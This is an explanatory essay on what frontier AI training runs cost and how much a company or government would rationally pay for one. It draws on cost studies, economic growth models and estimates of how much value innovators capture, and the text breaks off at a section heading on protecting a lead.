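# How much a company or government would rationally pay to train human-level AI

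## What a training run is and what it costs

A training run is one continuous computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model by adjusting the model's parameters to fit data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and their cost has risen for a decade. Companies pay for them because better models attract customers. Several companies also hope that a later run will produce human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all paid work, or at least the part done on a computer, as well as a skilled person.

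The most a company or government should pay for a training run that might produce human-level AI is its willingness to pay, the largest sum at which it would still rather have the run than keep the money. For a company, that sum depends on what human-level AI would be worth, how much of that worth the company could keep as profit, the odds that the run succeeds, and the effects of delays and rivals. A government may also count military security and benefits to its citizens. Comparing this sum with "the cost of training" requires knowing which cost is meant. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives figures of both $40 million and $800 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023. The figures don't conflict because they measure different costs.

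### From computation to model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them. The parameters start out random. During a training run, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment (a "token"). The program compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a great deal about language and the world. Developers usually then train the model further on tasks and graded answers, and the cost estimates below for recent models include this later stage.

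Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model that has a trillion parameters and uses all of them on each of 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into money like this:

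cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Denain and Wu base their calculation on an Nvidia chip with a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. They assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for the main part of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 30% and $2, the trillion-parameter run takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs $225 million. If 100,000 of these chips were linked to work on one computation, they would finish the run in 47 days.

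Developers pay for larger training runs because larger runs have worked. More computation, power and data have consistently led to better performance, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Researchers have measured this pattern by training many models of different sizes. They found that the error on unseen text falls along a smooth curve as parameters and data increase, a relationship they call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computation removes roughly the same proportion of the error that training can remove. Equal improvements therefore need ever larger multiples of computation, which is why budgets have grown exponentially.

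Because the curve is smooth, a developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and predict the error of a very large run before paying for it. However, the curve does not show which abilities will come with a lower error. A company can be fairly sure that a run ten times larger will produce a model that predicts text better, but still have little idea whether that model could do an accountant's job.

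### Four sums that people call the cost

Most of the confusion about what a training run costs arises because the chips remain useful after the run ends. The capital cost of a run is the full purchase price of the chips, buildings and power supply it uses. The amortised cost is the part of that capital cost that the run uses up, plus the cost of its energy.

Suppose one training run occupies an entire $50 billion cluster for 100 days, and the owner writes the cluster off over four years. The run uses up a little under 7% of the cluster's value (100 of 1,460 days), or about $3.4 billion, before energy and other operating costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At the same ratio, a $50 billion site would cost about $1.2 billion a year to operate, which adds only about $0.3 billion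 over 100 days.

The four-year figure is a judgement about how fast chips lose their value. Cottier and colleagues tie the loss to technical progress. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a year-old chip is worth about 72% of what it cost. Under their formula, applied to the whole $50 billion, the same 100 days cost $4.4 billion. Neither answer is wrong, and two published figures for large runs could easily differ by this much without any disagreement about the facts.

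GPT-4's capital cost was 20 times its amortised cost, and the ratio ranged from 10 to 100 across the models in the study. The ratio also depends on how long a run lasts. Using the same chips for twice as long doubles the amortised cost but leaves the capital cost unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018.

The total research cost of a model also includes small-scale experiments and abandoned runs before the final one, as well as pay for researchers and engineers throughout. For GPT-4, the amortised hardware cost of the entire development was about $90 million, excluding salaries, which is more than twice the cost of the final run.

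A company's yearly capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, differs from the cost of training a model, though news reports often cite the two together. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, far more than any training run has cost. Some of that money goes on leases and power contracts for capacity that does not exist yet. Much of the rest buys chips that are used to answer customers' questions or are rented out to other firms.

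Capital expenditure also reveals little about a developer that rents its computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reports from the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Its computing therefore appears as an operating expense, which was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The cloud companies bear the capital cost and recover it through the rent. Anthropic is also taking back some of the risk, as it has begun signing five-year leases for data centres of its own, with payments of $125.2 billion before interest. A commitment of that length is closer to buying a cluster than to renting one for 100 days.

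### The Cottier study

Most of what outsiders know about the history of these costs comes from Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They studied models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training computation at release. Their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers 45 such models, and a later revision of the paper covers 41. In both, the amortised cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, doubling about every nine months. The revised paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for the yearly factor.

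They estimated the figure from the bottom up. For each model, they found or estimated the number of chip-hours, looked up what the chips had cost, and added the cost of servers and networking. They depreciated this total to the date of the run, counted the value the hardware lost during training as part of the model's cost, and then added energy. As a check, they also multiplied the chip-hours by cloud rental prices at the time. This second method gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but costs were about twice as high on average. That is roughly what one would expect, since public rental prices include the cloud company's profit margin, and big developers either own their chips or negotiate private rates.

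On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the servers for 29%, the networking that connects the servers for 17%, and energy for about 9%. This breakdown excludes staff because it covers only the run.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including research staff and experiments: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost, including the shares they received as pay. Hardware made up 47 to 64% and energy 2 to 6%. These percentages are less certain than the ones for the final run. The GPT-4 paper lists 284 contributors but not how much time each of them gave, so Cottier and colleagues assumed a wide range, with a median of a fifth of full-time work. They also had to guess how much computing went into experiments, and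 assumed that total computing was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

The growth rate is the study's most reliable result, because an error that changes every model's estimated cost by the same proportion does not affect it. But individual models vary widely around the trend, and the rate rises to about 3 times a year if the models Google trained on its own chips are excluded. The price of those chips has to be estimated because Google does not sell them. The absolute figures are probably too low, because they leave out the data-centre buildings and whatever the developers paid for training data.

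### The largest runs in 2026

The study's data stop at the end of 2023, and developers have since become more secretive. The writer Dror Poleg keeps a running chart based on Epoch AI's database of models. He reports in *The price of the frontier* that, as of July 2026, the most expensive run on record had an amortised cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is about a doubling each year, somewhat slower than the earlier trend. The apparent slowdown may only reflect missing data. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on the training of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, are limited after early 2025. Those models are the most likely to have set a record, so the chart is better read as a lower bound.

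Denain and Wu calculated how much of three companies' spending on computing went to final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $0.5 billion (9.6%) of that was for the final runs of models it released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models they never released.

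For all three companies, the final run is the smaller part of research spending. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of its final-run spending went on a single video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Final runs take a larger share of the arithmetic than of the budget, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a well-tuned final run does.

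Research is itself only part of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of three companies over a full or partial year as follows. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, and the other two are based on share prospectuses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
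| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

The totals have grown quickly since. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

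If OpenAI splits its $50 billion between research and serving customers as Anthropic split its computing in 2025, about $30 billion would go to research. If 9.6% of that still goes to final training runs, they would cost about $3 billion for the year. At MiniMax's share, they would cost nearly $7 billion. OpenAI releases several models a year, so the most expensive single run must cost less than these totals. The totals are also based on rental prices, which were about twice the amortised cost in the Cottier study. A fair guess is that the largest runs of 2026 have an amortised cost between several hundred million dollars and two or three billion. The shares behind this guess are one and two years old, and either may have changed a lot.

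### Willingness to pay, and what to compare it with

Suppose a company would pay at most about $20 billion for a training run that might yield human-level AI. That maximum is its willingness to pay, whatever the run actually costs. The price is what the suppliers of chips, power and labour charge. If they charge $3.7 billion, as in the example of the 100-day run with its operating costs, the company pays that and gains about $16 billion by its own estimate. It has no reason to spend the difference unless a bigger run would improve the odds of success enough to justify it.

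A buyer's ability to pay is what it can raise from cash, profits, lenders and investors, and is separate from its willingness to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes leading laboratories that plan to deploy tens to hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, far more than their current profits and perhaps more than they can raise by themselves. These companies are evidently willing to pay, but their ability to do so depends on outside funding. A cash-rich firm that thinks human-level AI is a fantasy is able to pay but unwilling.

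Actual spending is the only one of these quantities that an outsider can observe directly, but it is an imperfect measure of willingness to pay for human-level AI. When a company freely buys something, this suggests that it values the purchase at no less than the price, but a computing bill covers many things. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the same quarter that it spent $5.6 billion on computing, so a good part of that spending would have made sense even for a company with no interest in human-level AI. A company may also spend less than it is willing to, for example because there aren't enough chips to buy.

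The cost to compare with willingness to pay depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to build a $50 billion cluster for one attempt has to consider the capital cost, minus whatever it could get from renting out or selling the cluster afterwards. It risks close to the $3.7 billion if other customers would rent the chips the day after a failed run, but nearly all of the $50 billion if nobody would want them.

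Once the cluster is built, its purchase price no longer matters in deciding whether to do another run. The cost of another run is the income the owner gives up by not using the chips for something else during those 100 days. When computing is scarce, this can be well above the amortised cost. Computing has been scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic told investors that computing on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals.

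A newcomer with no earlier research would have to spend even more. If its final run cost $3.4 billion and it split its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, it would also spend about $32 billion on other research computing. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for runs of this size, and a developer that could learn from others' published work might need much less.

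## What human-level AI would be worth

Estimates of what human-level AI would be worth usually start from the world's wage bill, everything employers pay for work in a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put it at about $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces. They argue that much of that sum would go to AI able to do every job. On this view, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning one year of the world's wages would be worth $50 billion, the price of the cluster in the earlier example.

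However, the wage bill measures how much money would change hands, not how much the world would gain. Suppose AI did exactly the work people do today for slightly less money, and the people it replaced found nothing else to do. Employers would pay AI companies almost $50 trillion a year that they now pay workers, but the world would have no more goods and services than before. The world gains when cheaper work leads to more production, or when the replaced workers do something else useful. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, builds the same distinction into a model of the American economy. When AI takes over a task in the model, the task's entire wage bill goes to the owners of machines, however small the saving. The estimates below are for the gain to the whole economy, and a developer would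 keep only part of it.

The $50 trillion wage bill also covers every job, while human-level AI might do only work done on a computer. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work, and these make up 62.4% of American employment. The same share of the world's wage bill would be about $31 trillion. This estimate is high because the category includes doctors and teachers, who do much of their work away from a computer, and because farm and manual workers make up a larger share of the workforce in poorer countries.

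### Why the wage bill may be too high

Skilled work is expensive because it is scarce, and AI would make it abundant. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the relative price of a task falls by 1%, customers buy only about 0.5% more of it. On that assumption, if AI did accounting for a tenth of today's price, customers would buy about three times as much accounting and spend about a third as much on it, so a $1 trillion market for human work would become a roughly $300 billion market for AI work.

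Cheap work of one kind also leaves the economy waiting for the other kinds. If AI drafts every legal document in seconds, a case still has to wait for a judge. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol: activities whose productivity lags take up a growing share of spending and hold back the total. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on a model of the world economy discussed below, has a formula for it. If people are spread evenly over all tasks and some tasks suddenly get unlimited AI labour, the economy's combined labour is multiplied by

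(share of tasks not automated)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the worse one task substitutes for another. With ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of tasks multiplies combined labour by only 2.25. At the model's default of −0.65, the multiple is 1.9 for a third of tasks, 2.9 for half and about 35 for nine tenths. Much of the value therefore arrives with the last tasks, and an AI that falls a little short of human level could be worth far less than one that gets there.

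A similar calculation gives a ceiling on the gains from AI that can do only cognitive work. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive work accounts for 37% of national income (62.4% of the 60% that goes to labour). If it became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 60% if the displaced workers stayed idle, and would roughly double if they all moved into the remaining jobs. Output would then stop rising until people built more machines and buildings, or until AI could do physical work too.

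AI needs robots to do physical work. Software can be copied instantly, but robots have to be built one at a time, and their cost reduces what the AI is worth. AI that does other kinds of work still needs chips. Under GATE's default settings, matching one person for a year on the hardest tasks takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A dollar of hardware in early 2025 supplied about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, so matching that person would require about $1 million of chips. For a task halfway up the model's scale of difficulty, the figure is about $30. These estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 100 or more, and the amounts fall as chips and software improve. Still, a company that had trained a human-level model in 2025 might have found it too expensive to use for the hardest jobs.

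Adoption also takes time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about a tenth of the work it could affect. Delay matters to anyone paying up front because, at a 5% discount rate, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 61 cents today.

### Why it may be too low

The wage bill includes only work that people buy at today's wages. If skilled work cost a hundredth as much, people would buy a great deal of work that nobody buys now, such as a private tutor for every child or a legal check of every rental contract. The supply of workers could also grow much faster. In GATE's default settings, the human labour force grows by 0.25% a year, while the number of digital workers can grow as fast as companies can install chips.

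The ceiling for cognitive work shows how large this effect could be. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so a 60% rise would be worth $66 trillion and a doubling $110 trillion. These gains are two to four times the $31 trillion that cognitive workers earn, even though the calculation assumes strong Baumol effects. But it also assumes unlimited free AI labour, which no developer could supply.

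AI could also speed up research, which would raise the productivity of everything else. Korinek and colleagues find that this adds little by 2030. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. New ideas accumulate slowly and get harder to find, so a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the stock by only about 0.35%.

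The treatment of research is probably the least reliable part of Korinek and colleagues' model. The model gives research a fixed share of national output, so AI increases research only by making the country richer. A laboratory that expects to run a million AI researchers expects AI to increase research directly. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they describe their estimate as likely a lower bound.

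### The GATE model

Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in March 2025. It simulates the world economy year by year and combines most of the forces described above. In the model, investment pays for computing, computing automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The model measures computing as "effective compute", the amount of arithmetic that chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Money can buy chips or fund research on better chips and software. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only with later purchases.

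Buying chips quickly is expensive, because factories take about two years to build. If x is the number of new chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply their price by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Buying enough to double the stock in a year (x = 1) therefore costs ten times the normal price.

Some of the computing goes into training, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. By default, the share of automated tasks starts to rise at about 10³⁰·⁵ effective FLOP and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵. In between, each tenfold increase automates roughly another seventh of all tasks. The trillion-parameter run in the previous section used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so full automation would take about ten orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, though better software would provide part of that increase. Letting a trained model work longer on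 each problem can also replace some training.

The figure for full automation is rough. It comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. Epoch AI gives a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ in the model's documentation.

The remaining computing runs digital workers, who can replace people perfectly on any automated task. People move to the tasks that are left. The Baumol formula combines all this labour, and a standard equation turns it into output:

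output = constant × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

A fictional "social planner" then divides the output between household consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the split that maximises a typical household's well-being over many decades, discounting future well-being by 5% a year. Extra money matters less to a household that is already rich. If its consumption doubles, the planner values its next dollar about 37% as much as before.

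Potlogea and Ho report that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Full automation is so valuable that getting it sooner justifies enormous spending. Suppose automation is worth $50 trillion a year and would otherwise arrive in eleven years. At a flat discount rate of 5%, getting it one year earlier is worth about $31 trillion today, which would justify the $25 trillion investment. The planner's own calculation is more complicated because it accounts for households becoming richer and output growing far above today's level.

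The $25 trillion is the world's total spending on everything related to AI, including chip factories and the chips that run finished models, so it is closer to capital expenditure than to the price of a training run. The largest cloud companies' AI capital expenditure for 2026 is nearly $700 billion, about a thirty-sixth as much. Much of the $25 trillion would also go toward paying extra to get chips quickly. The economic model starts from chip spending of $200 billion a year, and spending 125 times as much would buy only about four to seven times as many chips, depending on how fast the stock of chips was already growing.

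Two optional features make the planner more cautious. One makes it treat research as only a tenth as effective as it is, to represent companies that gain little from discoveries their rivals can copy. By itself, this barely changes the investment for 2025. The other makes the planner allow for a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. With both on, first-year investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion.

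Neither feature is a severe test. The discount on research doesn't reduce the returns from chips and data centres, so it doesn't represent a developer that keeps only a tenth of what its AI produces. A planner that assigns a 50% chance to automating every job is still much more confident than many investors would be.

### How far to trust the $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, lists immediate spending of nearly $20 trillion a year among the model's unrealistic predictions. It points to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every job, and advises readers to look for general patterns instead of precise numbers. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default prediction of 23% world growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

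Potlogea and Ho also admit that they can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower. Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or know something that the model leaves out. They nevertheless treat the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little. That inference seems weak, because the rapid automation that produces the implausible growth in 2027 also makes the planner spend so much in 2025. Anyone who rejects the growth figure therefore has reason to doubt the investment figure too.

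The outside economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) also object, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, that GATE uses one number for how well any task can replace any other, which makes trimming a hedge and driving a bus as interchangeable as any other pair. When they entered the most pessimistic settings the online version allows, it still showed the world economy growing by about 10% a year around 2030, so the model isn't much help in judging how likely a disappointing outcome is.

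In a review that Epoch AI published, another economist was more favourable but doubted that the relationship between people and AI would stay fixed as AI improves. An AI that starts as an assistant to experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. The reviewer also wanted more attention to new kinds of work for people, and noted that investors ignore the harm AI might do to others.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the model is far too cautious. In his view, it effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better than people, including the possibility that such AI would find quicker ways to build chips. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the outcome he considers most typical. Potlogea and Ho find it somewhat reassuring that they are criticized from both sides, but errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are about the same size, and nobody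 has measured either.

The biggest problem for a company deciding what to spend is that it isn't a social planner. The planner counts every benefit, including those that go to workers, customers and competing firms. It also never pays for the same training twice, whereas Benzell would divide the model's training compute among five leading laboratories doing much the same thing, though he adds that this might delay progress by only a year. Finally, the planner can direct a quarter of the world's output into AI without borrowing.

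The economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI offers a partial defence. In an idealised competitive market, investors would together choose what the planner chooses, except that they would not account for research benefits that spill over to others. So the $25 trillion could describe what all the world's investors would spend if markets worked perfectly and the model were right, but it is not what any one company should pay.

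### Lower estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate. According to Potlogea and Ho, he expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives his productivity estimate as about 0.07 percentage points a year. That adds up to about 0.7% over a decade, which would be worth nearly $800 billion a year if it applied worldwide.

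Acemoglu adds up the cost savings on individual tasks, giving each task a weight equal to its share of the economy. Korinek and colleagues start from the same method, which in their model looks like this:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × cost saving

In their middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a 36% fall in costs, expressed as a logarithm.) Acemoglu's result is lower because he thinks most of the tasks AI can currently help with are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. He estimates the near-term effect of realistic AI adoption, so a developer can learn little from his result about the value of a system that could do nearly all work. But it is a useful warning for anyone who counts on large revenue before such a system exists.

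Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the United States in 2030. The fifth row of the table is calculated from their assumptions so that the wage measure can be compared with their results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
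| Cost saving on work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Original wages for that work, as a share of GDP | 2.4% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Increase in GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The wages overstate the gain by half in the modest scenario, roughly match it in the substantial scenario, and greatly understate it in the extreme one. The GDP gains slightly overstate the benefit, though, because some of them come from extra machines and buildings that people must first save to pay for. In the substantial scenario, higher productivity accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the 8.3% increase in GDP.

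If the whole world followed the American path, the gains in the three scenarios would be worth about $2 trillion, $9 trillion and $35 trillion a year at today's level of output. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario. None of the three scenarios reaches full human-level AI. The model leaves out robots, and even in the extreme scenario AI does only about half of cognitive work by 2030, yet annual growth reaches 15% by then.

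Karger and colleagues came closer to asking about human-level AI itself in a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, slightly above official forecasts. They then asked respondents what would happen if, by 2030, AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. In this "rapid" scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

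Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year, while the experts as a whole expected around 4%. The scenario specified what AI could do but not how widely people would use it, so slow adoption explains some of the caution. In their general forecasts, economists also cited ageing populations, shortages of infrastructure and the slow effects of earlier technologies. These are good reasons to expect delays, but less convincing reasons to expect so little extra growth by 2050, two decades after machines could do most jobs. The economists were also much less sure about this scenario, and their forecasts for it varied widely.

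Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expect it at different times. Two directors of a company could therefore agree on the odds that a training run will produce human-level AI and still disagree widely about how much to pay for the run. If one expects AI to raise world economic growth from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, the extra output after five years would be about $6 trillion a year. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth exceeds 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks. A director who expects 20% growth would put the extra output after five years at about $150 trillion a year.

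## How much of that value a developer could keep

The captured share is the fraction of a technology's value that its developer receives as profit. Suppose a company pays an accountant $100,000 a year, and a developer offers AI that does the same work for $20,000. Running the AI costs the developer $12,000 in chips and power. If the accountant moves to an equally useful job, the world gains $88,000, because the accounting now uses $12,000 of resources instead of $100,000. The developer's profit before the cost of training is $8,000, so its captured share is 9%. The customer keeps the other $80,000.

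The share of the value a developer could keep depends on competition. A developer with no rivals could charge just under $100,000 and keep nearly the whole gain. If a rival sold an equally good model at cost, the price would fall to about $12,000 and the developer would keep almost none of the gain, although the world would gain just as much.

### What past innovators kept

In the best-known estimate, the economist William Nordhaus calculated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations (*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, 2004). The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that successful innovators earn unusually high profits until imitators catch up.

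Nordhaus couldn't observe these profits directly, so he inferred them from data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When a better method lowers costs, businesses can keep the saving, which raises their profits above the normal return on capital, or pass it on through lower prices. He used productivity data to estimate the savings and profit data to estimate how much of them businesses kept. The extra profits were only about 0.19% a year of the value of the capital in use. Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept around 7% of the gain at first and that this advantage then faded by about 20% a year, a rate he chose by judgement.

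A simplified version of the calculation shows how the two numbers combine. If an innovation is worth the same amount every year forever, then

captured share = initial share × d ÷ (d + f)

where d is the discount rate and f is the rate at which the advantage fades. With an initial share of 7%, a fade of 20% and a discount rate of 9%, the result is 2.2%. The table applies the same formula and discount rate to other cases.

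| Share kept at first | Advantage halves in 14 years | Halves in 3.5 years (Nordhaus) | Halves in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 19% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 39% | 19% | 5% |

Nordhaus's average of 2.2% covers every improvement in how businesses worked, including better management habits that nobody could own or sell. The maker of a patented drug may keep far more. The developer of human-level AI might also do better than average, since it could keep its model's parameters secret and charge for every use, and few companies could afford to compete. But AI companies have so far caught up with each other in months. A developer that kept 60% of the value at first but lost half its advantage every eight months would end up with 5%.

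Even a small share could be a great deal of money. If AI that did all cognitive work added $66 trillion a year to world output, the lower of the two earlier ceilings, 2.2% of that would be about $1.5 trillion a year.

### What shortens a lead

A developer's lead is the time during which its model is better than anything its rivals sell. In March 2026, four companies' models were almost level on a public website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The scores work like chess ratings, so the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. Against DeepSeek, a Chinese company that scored 1,424, they would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. Votes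 on single answers probably understate the differences that matter to a business, such as whether a model can finish a long task without supervision.

Some competitors give away open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with suitable chips can run these models and sell access. Because these sellers have no training costs to recover, they push the price towards the cost of running the model. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A developer that stopped improving its model would therefore soon compete with models customers could run at home. The lag varies, however, and Stanford HAI found that the gap between open and closed models nearly disappeared in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

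Imitators can also learn from the leader's own product through distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers contain much of what the leader paid to discover, and the imitator gets them for the price of an ordinary subscription or usage bill. The leader can try to spot and block such customers, but it can't stop selling answers without giving up its revenue. *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, a post in the economist Brad DeLong's newsletter, argues that distillation and competition from open-weight models will keep anyone from making a great fortune by selling access to language models.

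Followers also benefit from general progress in training methods. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the computation needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold each year. One commenter considered falls of 16- to 26-fold reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but thought they overstated real progress in catching up. If a 16-fold fall held for the largest runs, a rival could match a $3.4 billion training run a year later for about $210 million.

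### Falling prices

These pressures show up in what customers pay. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score over three years, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about one 725th of the price.

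Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive. If so, much of a model's profit comes in its first few months. Suppose human-level AI went on sale at $50,000 for work that a person does for $100,000. If the price then fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $3,800 after one year and $300 after two, by which time customers would keep more than 99% of the saving.

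*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the yearly fall, 5- to 10-fold, and attributes it to better software and hardware and to economic forces such as competition. Benchmarks also leave out part of the cost of real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the result, and that these costs probably fall more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that AI companies have used investors' money to sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

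A developer can keep its profit margin when prices fall if its costs fall as fast. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they look because the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run. But if a developer's price and costs both fall 13-fold, it has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same profit. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumption about demand, customers would buy only about 3.6 times as much.

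So far, companies have made up the difference by selling better models. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times what it was a year earlier. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, less than 4% of the total. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of those customers would have kept paying for the older models if nothing better had come out, so a model's natural earning life may be longer than six months. Still, a developer that plans to recover the cost of a training run over five years is counting on a model to keep earning for that long, which hasn't happened yet.

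Human-level AI might break this pattern, because customers who need only an adequate accountant won't keep paying more for a better one. Once several companies sold models that could do a job as well as a skilled person, further improvement would earn a premium only in work where better-than-human performance is worth more, such as research or trading.

### What could protect a lead

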